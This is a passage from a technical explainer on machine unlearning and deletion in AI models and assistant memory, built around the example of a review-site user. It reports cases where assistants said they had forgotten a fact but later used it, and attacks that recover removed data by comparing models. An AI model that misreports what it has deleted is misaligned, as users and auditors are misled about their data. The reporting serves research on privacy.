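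The model had a billion parameters and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. When an article's sinks were switched off, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article. It averaged 56.0% on four general language tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. The review site could make each user a source, but it would have to decide this before training, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for much larger models.

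Switching off Dana's sinks also leaves their parameters in the file. The program uses a source's identifier to work out which sinks to switch on for it, so anyone with the file and Dana's identifier could switch hers on again. The operator can delete the sinks instead by setting their parameters to zero, but other sources share them. Each removal would wipe 100 of the 8,000 sinks, and after 80 removals the remaining sources would have lost about 63% of theirs. Ghosal and colleagues tested switching sinks off but not deleting them. Deletion seems practical only for a few requests between retrainings.

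### Certified removal

Certified removal allows a small difference from retraining but puts a mathematical limit on it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare two models. One comes from training on all the data, D, and then applying a removal step, M, to take out a record x. The other comes from training without x in the first place. If A is the training procedure, removal is ε-certified when, for every set T of possible models,

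e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] ÷ Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

The inequality for certified removal has the same form as the one for differential privacy, but certified removal lets a site make full use of a user's data until the user leaves.

For simple models, Guo and colleagues use one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve:

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹Δ.

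Δ is the gradient of the removed record's error, or how fast that error changes as the parameters change. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total error on the remaining records curves. In the trained model, the gradients of all the records' errors sum to zero. Removing Dana's record takes Δ out of that sum, and dividing Δ by the curvature estimates how far the parameters must move to bring the sum back to zero.

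The café's mean is a model of this kind, since 4.3 is the number with the smallest total squared error for the ten ratings. Dana's squared error is (4.3 − 1)², and its derivative is Δ = 2 × 3.3 = 6.6. Each of the nine remaining ratings adds 2 to the curvature, so H = 18. The new parameter is 4.3 + 6.6 ÷ 18 = 4.67, the same as the recomputed mean. The step is exact for any model that minimises squared error in this way, because the curvature is the same everywhere.

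With other models, a trace remains. Suppose the site uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance that a rater gives the café five stars. Six of the ten raters did, so the model predicts 60%. Retraining without Dana would give 6 ÷ 9, or 66.7%, but updating the existing model with one Newton step gives 66.4%. No training on nine ratings could produce 66.4%, so anyone who knows that there are nine can tell that the site has removed someone. Even a small difference from the retrained model can therefore reveal the deleted record.

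Guo and colleagues hide this trace by adding a random term to the training objective, so the site has to prepare for removals before training the model. The errors of successive removals can add up, so the site also has to keep a running total and retrain before the total exceeds what the random term can hide. A second Newton step would also help, bringing the prediction to 66.67%. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) compares one and two steps for logistic regression with many parameters.

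The proof requires an error curve shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. A deep network has many low points, and a Newton step may not lead to one that retraining would have reached. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have 10^18 entries. One way around these problems is to apply certified removal only to a simple final layer on top of a network trained on public data. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the guarantee then does not cover the underlying network. If that network learned from Dana's public review, the certificate for the final layer does not show that the review's influence on the network is gone.

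### Approximate unlearning in language models

Most large language models have no removable parts and no certificate. A developer who can't afford to retrain one has to alter the finished model. The usual approach is further training with a "forget set", such as Dana's reviews, and one of these objectives:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and raises the model's error on the forget set.
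- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the forget set less likely, but compares the model with its original version and pushes less hard as the two move apart.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the numbers that the model computes internally when it reads the forget set, so that later layers have little to work with.

*Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, and gradient ascent to unlearn particular texts.

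Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the error it increases has no upper limit. The error for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a probability of one half has an error of 0.7, one in a hundred has 4.6, and one in a million has 13.8. *BLADE* (2026) describes how the resulting changes to the model can grow until it is no longer useful. Developers therefore add a second objective that keeps the error low on other data. *BLADE* adjusts the balance between the two objectives during training, because a fixed balance can't adapt when performance on the other data becomes harder to preserve.

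Some methods leave the original parameters unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small extra layers called adapters, which at first have no effect, and trains only those. This takes little compute and is easy to reverse. For erasure, the reversibility is a drawback, because anyone with the file can remove the adapters and recover the original model, including whatever it retained of Dana's review.

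The damage to other knowledge can be considerable. Ghosal and colleagues applied gradient ascent and NPO to single Wikipedia articles for up to five passes. They measured recall as the probability of the correct answer to a fill-in-the-blank question divided by the average probability of plausible wrong answers, and counted a fact as known if this ratio was above 1. Both methods reduced the ratio for facts in related articles about as fast as for facts found only in the target article. On the review site, the assistant might lose other customers' accounts of the café along with Dana's.

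Ghosal and colleagues also tested how easily a model relearns text that has been removed. They trained a billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, then tried to remove the books. If the removal had worked, the model should have needed as much training to relearn the books as a model that had never seen them. They trained it briefly on part of the books and measured its error on the rest. This training undid the removal by NPO within ten steps. The model with removable sinks relearned the books at about the same rate as one that had never seen them.

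That result comes from one small model, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. However, they cite two other groups that found similar weaknesses in 2025. One reversed unlearning by training the model further, and the other found that just rounding a model's parameters to save memory could bring back information that unlearning was supposed to have removed.

Knowledge can also survive without any further training. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate methods leave the information recoverable from a model's internal layers, even when tests of its outputs indicate success. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that no longer states a fact directly can often still infer it from related facts. For example, an assistant might not say how Dana rated the café, but still connect Dana with the only complaint about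 cold eggs and that complaint with a one-star rating. The paper's proposed remedy is to unlearn the supporting facts as well, which improves forgetting but removes information that nobody asked to erase.

Repeated requests make each of these problems worse. Graßhoff and colleagues report that a model's performance may decline exponentially as it unlearns more data. If each removal reduced the model's remaining ability by 0.1%, a thousand removals would leave 37% of it. *MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated unlearning in models that handle images and text, proposes keeping the original model intact and loading an adapter when a prompt requires it. It describes handling a million requests as an open problem. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guaranteeing forgetting and unlearning in very large models among the unsolved challenges. For now, a controller that has only applied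 approximate unlearning to a language model should not tell Dana that it has removed the data.

### Removing records and suppressing facts

Even completely removing Dana's records might not give Dana what they want. Suppose the site retrains its language model without Dana's review, but another user has written that Dana waited forty minutes for cold eggs. The assistant can still repeat the story.

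*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often expect unlearning to achieve two different goals. Removal takes the influence of particular training records out of a model. Suppression stops the model from producing certain content. Suppression leaves Dana's story in the parameters, and the model can still produce the story even after a developer removes Dana's records.

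A model can also produce personal information that was never in its training data. For example, if a developer retrains a model without a person's records and a user then enters that person's address and other details, the model may infer something about the person's health from what it learned about similar people. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures can still draw Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include photographs of him taken at places such as Disney World. Ghosal and colleagues found that a model retrained without a particular Wikipedia article could still predict some facts that appeared in no other Wikipedia article.

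Bogen and colleagues do not conclude that removal is useless. If the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, removing the records may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences from other people's data. If Dana objects to what the assistant tells strangers, the site has to control those outputs, for example with a filter, though Dana may also want the records removed.

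For language models, it can be hard even to identify which records to remove. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a request may name a fact or an ability that the model could have learned from any number of unknown texts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate words for two tasks. "Untraining" removes the influence of given examples, while "unlearning" also removes the wider pattern they represent. A developer who has found a hundred insults in the training data probably wants unlearning, so that the model stops insulting people in general. Dana's request calls for untraining, because a model that unlearned the whole pattern might lose what it learned from every complaint about slow service.

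Other researchers are more hopeful about unlearning, though they do not directly answer Bogen and colleagues. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, argue that unlearning could help companies comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act if researchers close the gaps between current methods and what those laws require. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests designing training as SISA does, so that developers can verify removal. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi are closer to the sceptics. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, they argue that it remains unclear whether unlearning methods match the field's ethical goals.

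The distinction between removal and suppression holds up well, since no training method can stop a model from inferring what the remaining data implies. Bogen and colleagues also considered exact removal largely impractical for generative AI, but that argument is now weaker because FlexOlmo and the model with sinks show that developers can build language models with removal in mind. Neither design helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

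### Comparing the old model with the new

Removing someone from a model can reveal their data to anyone who has used the model both before and after the removal. In the café's one-number model, an observer can reverse the Newton step. The parameter rose from 4.3 to 4.67, and multiplying the difference by the curvature, 18, gives a gradient of 6.6. Since the gradient is 2 × (4.3 − Dana's rating), Dana's rating was 1.

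Individual records are harder to detect in larger models, but not impossible to detect. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which access to a model before and after unlearning made membership inference more successful, and others in which attackers reconstructed the removed data with high confidence. Both exact and approximate unlearning methods carry this risk.

A very precise removal may make the comparison easier. With SISA, 19 of the 20 models stay the same when Dana leaves, so every change in the vote comes from Dana's partition. With Tavory and colleagues' bins, most removal requests change only the totals that the requester contributed to. Full retraining with a new random order changes every parameter a little, which makes Dana's influence somewhat harder to isolate.

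Certified removal does not solve this problem, because its guarantee compares the altered model with a retrained one and does not cover an observer who also has the original model. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces this weakness to the definition of perfect retraining, which specifies the outputs without limiting what they reveal. The same gap allows the attacks that Cohen and colleagues constructed against people whose data was not removed.

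As with averages, the site can reduce the risk by handling departures in batches. It can also show only the model's answer, without the exact probabilities. If it has published the parameters, people will keep old copies, and only differential privacy in the original training limits what they can learn by comparing those copies with the new model.

### Choosing a method

| Model | Method | Main limit |
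|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour recommender | Delete the person's examples | None worth mentioning, even with many requests |
| Linear regression | Subtract the person from stored totals | The site must have kept the totals |
| Logistic regression | Newton step with noise | Errors add up, so the site must retrain occasionally |
| Decision trees | Update stored statistics and rebuild the affected branches | Needs a special training method |
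| Small neural network | Retrain on a schedule | The schedule must fit the legal deadline |
| Neural network that takes days to train | Partition by user | Little gain beyond three requests per partition |
| Language model adapted to a site's own data | Start again from the bought model and repeat the adaptation | The bought model may contain the person too |
| Language model with one expert per dataset | Retrain or drop the affected expert | No help if the person is in the shared data |
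| Ordinary large language model | Leave the person out of the next version and suppress outputs until then | The current version still contains the person's influence |

Shrishak also describes the option of training with differential privacy and replacing the whole model only after a certain number of erasure requests.

The volume of requests can matter more than the size of the model. Suppose the site's model takes two days to train, and the site handles requests in monthly batches early enough to meet the deadline. With five requests a month, 20 partitions reduce the work to 23% of a full run. With 150 requests a month, practically every partition needs retraining, so the site would do better to train one model on all the remaining data, which takes no longer and will probably be more accurate. Retraining the affected partitions every day, for five people at a time, would take more work,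 because thirty such runs add up to almost seven full ones.

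## Removing a person from an AI assistant's memory

An AI assistant can build up a detailed record of a person without changing its model's parameters. The review site's assistant does this by keeping notes on what each user has told it and adding the relevant ones to the prompt when that user asks a new question. Forgetting a message therefore doesn't require machine unlearning. But a language model writes most of these notes, and nobody can tell from reading a note which messages influenced it.

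If Dana leaves the site, the site can delete her whole private memory at once. Deletion is harder when she wants to keep using the assistant but have it forget one thing, or when her messages have gone into notes that other people use. Suppose Dana wrote to the assistant in March that she was pregnant and wanted no raw fish. In April she asks it to forget that message.

### How an assistant writes its memory

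Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe how notes accumulate in mem0, an open-source program that adds memory to assistants:

1. When a message arrives, the program searches its store for related notes. It gives the model those notes, the new message and a few recent messages.
2. The model writes new notes, such as single facts, corrections to older facts, or a summary of the conversation.
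3. The program computes an embedding of each note for later searches.
4. In later conversations the program retrieves these notes, and the model writes further notes from them.

In one test run, a model wrote 967 notes from 2,795 messages. From Dana's message, a model might record the fact "Dana is pregnant", then summarize that day's conversation, and a week later write a profile stating that she is avoiding raw fish, soft cheese and wine until autumn. Most readers would guess from the profile that she is pregnant, even though it doesn't mention pregnancy.

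The embeddings are another copy. In a test reported in *Ghost Vectors*, researchers loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into three vector databases and deleted 500 of them. One database, ChromaDB, returned nothing when queried for a deleted record, but the researchers could still extract all 500 embeddings from its index almost unchanged. This kind of index links each embedding to its neighbours and is searched by following those links, so removing one embedding could make others unreachable. In another database, Weaviate, the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

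### What users can delete today

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting either one leaves the other. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but leaves the source in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

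Google recently added a window to Gemini that shows what the assistant has stored about the user (Ellis, 2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*). Such a window helps users find things to delete, but it may not list everything. OpenAI warns that its own memory summary can omit details.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of deletion failing in three products. ChatGPT used a fact again after the user had asked it to forget the fact. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user it would not keep the fact, but mentioned it in a later reply because it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete single messages, but its earlier replies still revealed what a deleted message had contained. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

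*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how often systems forget information on request, using 50 invented conversations with 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests, so a system that never stored a fact gets no credit for forgetting it. To pass a request, a system must withhold the fact under direct and indirect questioning, still answer questions about other facts, and still be able to learn new ones.

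None of the six memory systems passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Passing requires success on every question, so the overall figure understates how well the systems do on any one task. But even on direct questions about the forgotten facts, they scored only about 7% to 41%.

Most of the systems did nothing useful with the request. One stored it as another message, and another wrote its notes once and never edited them. LangMem did delete notes, but when used with one language model it also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as a street address. *Always-On Agents*, which classified 435 works, found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or discarding it.

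### What survives in summaries

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (June 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a summary preserves after its source is deleted. They planted random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in 50 chat histories, let an assistant store the chats, deleted the codes in several ways and then tried to extract them by questioning the assistant.

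When the assistant stored only raw messages, the questions extracted 79% of the codes before deletion and none afterwards. When it stored summaries of key facts, they extracted 21% both before and after Chen and colleagues deleted the raw text. Summarising had dropped most of the codes, which is good for privacy, but deleting the raw text did not remove the codes that remained in the summaries. A second model gave nearly the same result, 22%.

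Chen and colleagues then tried three repairs: rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, deleting every copy of the code, and replacing the code with a marker. All three reduced recovery to zero. But they tested only for the exact code, so they could not detect a paraphrase. If the site replaced the word "pregnant" in Dana's notes with a marker, the list of foods would still reveal her pregnancy.

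*AfterDeleteBench*, from October, compares pairs of assistants. One receives a secret code, builds its memory and then deletes the source record. The other goes through the same steps but never receives the code. Much as in the EDPB's with-and-without test, any difference in what the two reveal must come from the deleted record.

A single question recovered the code from 68% of the exposed assistants in one set of 200 and from 64% in another. None of the unexposed assistants revealed it. The leak is unsurprising because the summary in this set-up is just the source records joined together. The test recovered none of the codes that were spread over several records, which made up a quarter of the total. It recovered 91% of the remaining codes in the first set and 85% in the second.

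A second experiment made it easier for the models to reassemble a code. The memory held the code's three parts (a region, a word and a number) under separate labels, and the rule for joining them was public. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the set of codes. When the number was missing, no model produced a full code, but most replies still disclosed the region and the word. Dana's profile is similar, since the three foods are the parts and common knowledge about pregnancy is the rule for combining them.

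Deleting or rebuilding every summary that depended on the source record brought recovery to zero in these tests. This relied on a complete record of which summaries came from which sources, which the benchmark kept. The experiments also showed that a score of zero can mislead auditors. In one version, two models officially scored zero because the prompt specified one answer format and the scoring program checked for another. For one set of codes, about three quarters of their replies contained the code.

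### Tainted messages

To find out what to delete in a real conversation, Ohrimenko starts from the text that the model receives when it writes a reply, known as the context. A message taints a reply if it was in the context of that reply. It also taints the reply if it was in the context of an earlier reply that was itself in the context, and so on through any number of steps. Writing Dep(m) for the messages to delete along with m,

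Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context contained m.

Ohrimenko illustrates the closure of a message within a conversation with an assistant that receives only the last five messages. In message 1, the user mentions living in Paris. The assistant uses that fact in message 4, and message 8 still reflects it, although message 1 was no longer in the context. Limiting how far back an assistant can look therefore doesn't make it forget.

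Under this definition, if an ordinary chatbot has the previous exchange in its context for every reply, each message taints all later ones. Forgetting one message would then mean deleting everything after it in the conversation.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model at most five stored messages, the ones most similar to the new question. It records which messages went into each reply. When the user asks to delete something, it finds the matching messages, follows the recorded links and deletes everything derived from them.

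She tested it with 100 invented people, each of whom told an assistant ten facts and then asked it to forget one:

| Assistant | Correct answers about the forgotten fact |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant with memory | 96% to 98.5% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% |
| Assistant with no memory, which can only guess | 1% to 1.7% |

DeLLM still answered the questions about other facts correctly. In a test with longer biographies, one ordinary assistant's accuracy on questions about the facts it had been asked to forget rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests to forget had repeated the facts and so brought them closer to the questions.

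Giving the model less context can make its answers less accurate. On conversations written by people, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with one model, compared with 84% for an assistant that received the whole conversation. On the long biographies, though, DeLLM was more accurate, probably because it left out irrelevant text.

A simpler system would search for messages similar to the one the user wants to delete, without recording any links. In a test with 20 of the invented people, such a system matched DeLLM's deletion rate only with a very loose definition of "similar". Its accuracy on the facts it should have kept then fell from 100% to about 26%.

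A system can regenerate replies influenced by an unwanted message instead of deleting them. The method in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) returns an assistant to its state just before the message. Without that message, it then regenerates what followed, including summaries and the model's cached calculations. This closely resembles the replay in the definition of deletion as control. In the paper's tests, the method produced results indistinguishable from a full reset with up to nine times less recomputation. Deleting only the stored memory left the leakage unchanged.

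Neither method deals with old backups or with deleted text that remains on disk. DeLLM's definition of deletion even allows a system to keep a message and mark it as unavailable to the model.

### Keys that follow the lineage

Linera, which Ameur and colleagues published in November, is designed for a stricter test. It assumes that after the request a thief obtains the current keys and every file the site has ever stored, including backups. The thief should still learn nothing from Dana's message or any note based on it.

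**Recording the parents.** When the model writes a note, Linera records everything in the model's context as the note's parents: the new messages, the recent ones and every retrieved note. It doesn't try to work out which of them the model used. The reasoning is that a model cannot put Dana's message into a note if it never received the message, directly or through another note, so any note outside the closure is free of the message's influence.

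Linera encrypts each message with a separate key and computes each note's key from the keys of all its parents and a secret number for the note. Suppose the keys had only two digits and Linera added these numbers and kept the last two digits of the sum. If a note has two parents with keys 31 and 58, and its own number is 20, the sum is 109 and the note's key is 09. Someone who has lost the 31 but still has the other two numbers knows only that the key is the last two digits of 78 plus an unknown number, so every key from 00 to 99 is equally possible. The real system uses a hash function instead of addition.

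**Destroying one key.** Linera calculates the message keys from a tree-structured master secret instead of storing them in a list. With eight messages, the secret starts as one random value. A hash function turns it into two values, one for messages 1 to 4 and one for messages 5 to 8. The function then turns each of these into two more, and a third step gives one key per message.

To forget message 6, Linera keeps three values: the one for messages 1 to 4, the one for messages 7 and 8, and the key for message 5. It discards the key for message 6 and every value above these in the tree. Linera can recalculate the other seven keys from the three values it kept. Nobody can recalculate the sixth, because the hash function cannot be reversed. Cryptographers call this puncturing the key. The real tree has 32 levels, so forgetting a message adds at most 32 small values, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

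Once Dana's key is destroyed, nobody can compute the key to any note written even partly from her message, or from those notes in turn. The site doesn't have to find the notes, and the copies in its backups become unreadable too. In ordinary cryptographic erasure, where each item has a separate key, destroying the key to Dana's message would leave the note "Dana is pregnant" readable under its own key.

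Linera also encrypts the embeddings in small groups, and each group's key depends on every embedding in it. To forget an embedding, Linera decrypts its group, destroys the key and rebuilds the group from the remaining embeddings.

Ameur and colleagues tested this by planting 71 secrets, such as a door code together with an invented name, in ten long conversations containing 5,953 messages. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the notes, either from whole sessions and retrieved older summaries or from four messages at a time. After the user asked the assistant to forget all 71 secrets, the attacker received every file and the current keys. The attacker succeeded by finding the exact secret, by using an embedding to pick it out from 100 candidates, or by finding a readable note on the same topic.

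| Method of forgetting | Secrets recovered, notes from whole sessions | Secrets recovered, notes from four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Separate key for each item | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, guessing the parents | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, recording all parents | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys removed the remains of deleted messages from the disk, but secrets still leaked through the model's notes about whole sessions. The model had copied 60 of the 71 secrets into those notes word for word.

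Ameur and colleagues also tested mem0 in ordinary use. They gave it six messages containing three secret details, searched its notes for the topics to forget and deleted every match. No remaining note mentioned a secret, but all three details were still in the program's files. Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted notes by design.

### How much else disappears

With Linera, a thief found none of the secrets in mem0, but only one of mem0's 11 notes survived. Mem0 gives the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a note, so nearly every note was derived partly from a forgotten message.

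A short formula predicts the damage. Suppose a note depends on f messages, counting those behind any summaries the model received, and users ask to forget a random share p of all messages. The note survives only if none of its f messages is among them. Each message has a probability of 1 − p of being kept, so the probability that the note survives is about

(1 − p)^f.

If users erase 1% of all messages, a note that depends on four messages survives with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so about 4% of such notes disappear. For a note that depends on 100 messages, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% disappear.

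In the test with whole sessions, the average note depended on 181.5 messages, and forgetting 1% of the messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes. Applying the formula to the average gives 84%, which is too high because notes vary in how many messages they depend on. For example, if half the notes depend on 20 messages and half on 340, the average is 180, but 82% of the first group and 3% of the second survive, so 57% of all the notes disappear. Applying the formula to each note separately and averaging the results gives 77.2%. The remaining difference may partly be chance, since the measured figure comes from only three random selections of messages.

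The best remedy is to have the model write from less text. Ameur and colleagues tested different amounts of text on two conversations, using a smaller model. The answer score in the last column measures, from 0 to 100, how many words an answer shares with the correct one. It was taken before any request to forget.

| Text given to the model | Average messages behind a note | Notes lost after forgetting 1% | Notes lost after forgetting 10% | Answer score |
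|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 messages | 7.0 | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 messages | 11.7 | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| Whole session and older summaries | 126.2 | 64.4% | 100% | 12.9 |

In these tests, the notes that were easiest to erase safely also gave the best answers. That may not hold for everything people want from an assistant. A model that reads four messages at a time can record that Dana complained about slow service on Tuesday, but it can't detect that she has complained about it in five cafés since January. A note about such a pattern depends on many messages, so it is likely to disappear when the user deletes one of them.

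The site can also use the surviving messages to rewrite notes lost when it forgets a message. With the larger model and notes on whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages lowered the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the notes for the 169 affected sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. With notes that each covered four messages, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting 57 short passages restored it. The encryption itself adds little time. Forgetting a message took about 9 milliseconds in a store of a million items whose notes came directly from messages.

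### Deleting too much or guessing

Most of what Linera deletes probably had nothing to do with the forgotten message. If Dana mentioned her pregnancy and a broken umbrella in the same conversation, deleting the message about her pregnancy also deletes the note about the umbrella. An apparent fix is to record only the parents that influenced each note.

Ameur and colleagues tried a version that records only the three items in the context whose embeddings are closest to the new note. In a first test with 35 secrets, it erased 56 items, whereas Linera erased 526 when it recorded every parent. But it missed some of the messages that the model had used in its summaries, leaving notes that revealed the topic of three secrets. With the larger model it left 13 of 71. It left none when the model wrote from four messages at a time, presumably because picking three items out of four rarely misses anything.

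A site that deletes too many notes can rewrite them, but it can't take back a secret that someone has read. This is a reason to record every parent of a note, keep the context small and rewrite afterwards. Ameur and colleagues say that an operator who guesses should not claim to have erased derived data. Guessing is more defensible for a change of preference, such as a user no longer liking bakeries, than for a health condition. Rewriting also reduces privacy, because the site must keep original messages that it might otherwise have deleted after writing its notes.

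A less drastic option in DeLLM shows the user every message it is about to delete and why. Dana could then decide whether to keep the umbrella, but she would have to read the notes carefully to spot an indirect clue.

### What the keys cannot reach

The zero in Linera's results requires that no old copy of the master secret survive in a backup, as with any cryptographic erasure, so the site might keep the secret in a dedicated security chip. Linera must also record everything the model receives. If another tool reads the memory and passes text to the model without going through Linera, the record of the resulting notes' parents will be incomplete.

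The guarantee also covers only one message at a time and assumes that messages are independent, which they often aren't. If Dana wrote in a later message that she still couldn't drink wine for another four months, that message has no parents, so it survives. Ohrimenko gives a similar example: someone deletes the fact that they live in Paris but has also mentioned running beside the Seine. The user has to find such messages or let the site search for them, which risks deleting too much.

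The site also cannot recall information that has already left its systems. If the assistant emailed a restaurant to ask for a menu suitable for a pregnant guest, the restaurant still has the email. The assistant might also learn of the pregnancy again, for instance from a medical appointment in Dana's calendar. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines forgetting for such assistants as removing private information from the model's parameters, its stored memory and what it can obtain through its tools.

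Most of these experiments rely heavily on invented facts or codes. Nobody could guess a random code, so a match proves a leak, but real secrets are easier to rephrase and infer. The models in the Linera and *AfterDeleteBench* tests were also small by current standards. Ameur and colleagues note that larger models might copy secrets more or less often, which would change the results for ordinary deletion but not Linera's guarantee.

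### Memory that several people share

Suppose Dana and Priya are planning a dinner in a group chat with the assistant. Priya writes that Dana is pregnant, so they need a place with cooked food. The assistant records that the group avoids raw fish. Dana later asks it to forget her pregnancy.

*AIM* (2026), a design for memory shared by several users and assistants, never lets a user delete a memory that belongs to someone else and ignores any request to do so. This stops one member from sabotaging the group's notes. The rule is too crude for erasure requests, because Priya's message describes Dana and so relates to Dana under the GDPR, whoever wrote it. The site has to consider the request on its merits, including Priya's interest in keeping her own message. The assistant's note is the site's own work, and the site should rewrite it from whatever messages remain.

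Shared memory also needs rules about who may read what. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared-memory systems, tests whether they are useful to people entitled to the information, keep it from everyone else, and make deleted facts unrecoverable. No method did well on all three. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a store that records where each memory came from and who may use it. In tests, the store could reconstruct the full origin of its memories, but it had a flaw, since corrected, in how it checked access when programs requested a memory by its number.

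For shared notes, the survival law should count people instead of messages, because when someone leaves, all their messages are usually removed together. For example, if each of the assistant's café summaries draws on ten reviewers and 1% of the site's users leave, about 10% of the summaries contain something from a person who has left. With 500 reviewers per summary, more than 99% do. The site could limit each summary to a few reviewers, rewrite all the summaries once a month, or store a short note on each review and combine the notes only when a visitor asks. The last option lets it delete Dana's note about the cold eggs without changing anyone else's, provided it doesn't store the combined answers.

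## When the influence cannot be removed

Suppose the review site has deleted Dana's reviews, recomputed its means and rankings, and rewritten the assistant's notes, but still uses a language model it trained on users' reviews. Retraining the model would take weeks, and approximate unlearning might leave Dana's reviews recoverable. The site has to decide whether it may decline to retrain, and what it owes Dana if it does.

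### Weighing the cost

France's regulator, the CNIL, addresses this in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026), which covers models that are not anonymous under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. The CNIL thinks that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous.

The CNIL tells controllers to weigh the risk to the person against the burden on the business. The risk depends on how sensitive the data is and what harm the model could do by repeating it. The risk also includes false statements, such as a false claim that someone has died or committed a crime. The burden depends on whether a remedy is feasible, how much computing, staff and money it would require, and what environmental damage it would cause.

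In one of the guidance's examples, a large language model correctly informs users about the roles of certain public figures, and one of those figures asks to be erased. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another example, a developer has trained a model for insurance companies on real cases, and a claimant discovers that certain questions make it reveal his financial settlement. The developer must in principle propose a solution, even though the claimant never objected to being in the training data.

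These cases differ in more than cost. A politician's office is public knowledge that other people have reason to look up, while an insurance settlement is private. The CNIL also doesn't go as far as saying that the insurance model needs retraining, so a reliable filter might be enough. Dana's case is in between, because she published the review herself but under a name that strangers can look up. If the review had mentioned that she was pregnant, her case would be much more like the claimant's.

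The cost of retraining for one person depends heavily on timing. Suppose a full run costs €200,000. If the site retrains for Dana alone, that one request costs €200,000. If it waits until 40 people have asked, each request costs €5,000. If it already planned to train a new version in the spring, leaving Dana out costs almost nothing. A controller that cites the price of a full run should therefore have to explain why it can't leave the person out of the next one.

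The CNIL allows this kind of periodic retraining. If the next run comes after the legal deadline for answering the request, the controller can use a filter in the meantime. It should also tell the person whether it has applied the request to the training data, the model or both. Otherwise Dana might read "we have deleted your data" and assume the model no longer contains it.

The CNIL warns that if techniques for unlearning and for identifying people improve, controllers will have to grant some requests that they can refuse today. The site should therefore record why it refused, and review that reason before each new model. Researchers have also built language models with removable parts, so "the technology did not allow it" is now a weaker excuse for models not yet trained.

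### Whether cost is a defence at all

The CNIL's position conflicts with Juliussen and colleagues' argument, cited by Graßhoff and colleagues, that Article 17 can support a demand for full retraining. The legal part of that argument doesn't depend on whether a cheaper method could achieve the same result. If a model contains Dana's personal data and one of the six grounds applies, Article 17 requires the controller to erase that data, and none of the five exceptions mentions expense. The article mentions the cost of implementation only in the paragraph about telling other controllers that someone has requested erasure.

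The CNIL takes its balancing test from the right to object. It treats erasure as essentially a consequence of an objection, which a controller can resist if it has compelling legitimate grounds. The test fits a site that relied on its legitimate interests to train its model. It fits less well if Dana consented to the training and has withdrawn her consent, or if the site had no right to train on her reviews, because those grounds for erasure involve no weighing of interests. The controller could still appeal to the GDPR's preamble, which requires respect for other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

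Controllers might also argue that removal would damage the model. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it unclear how much damage would justify a refusal. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, and that unlearning can harm some groups of people more than others. These are good reasons to be wary of approximate unlearning, but weak reasons to keep one person's data in the next full training run, since leaving it out would hardly change the model's accuracy.

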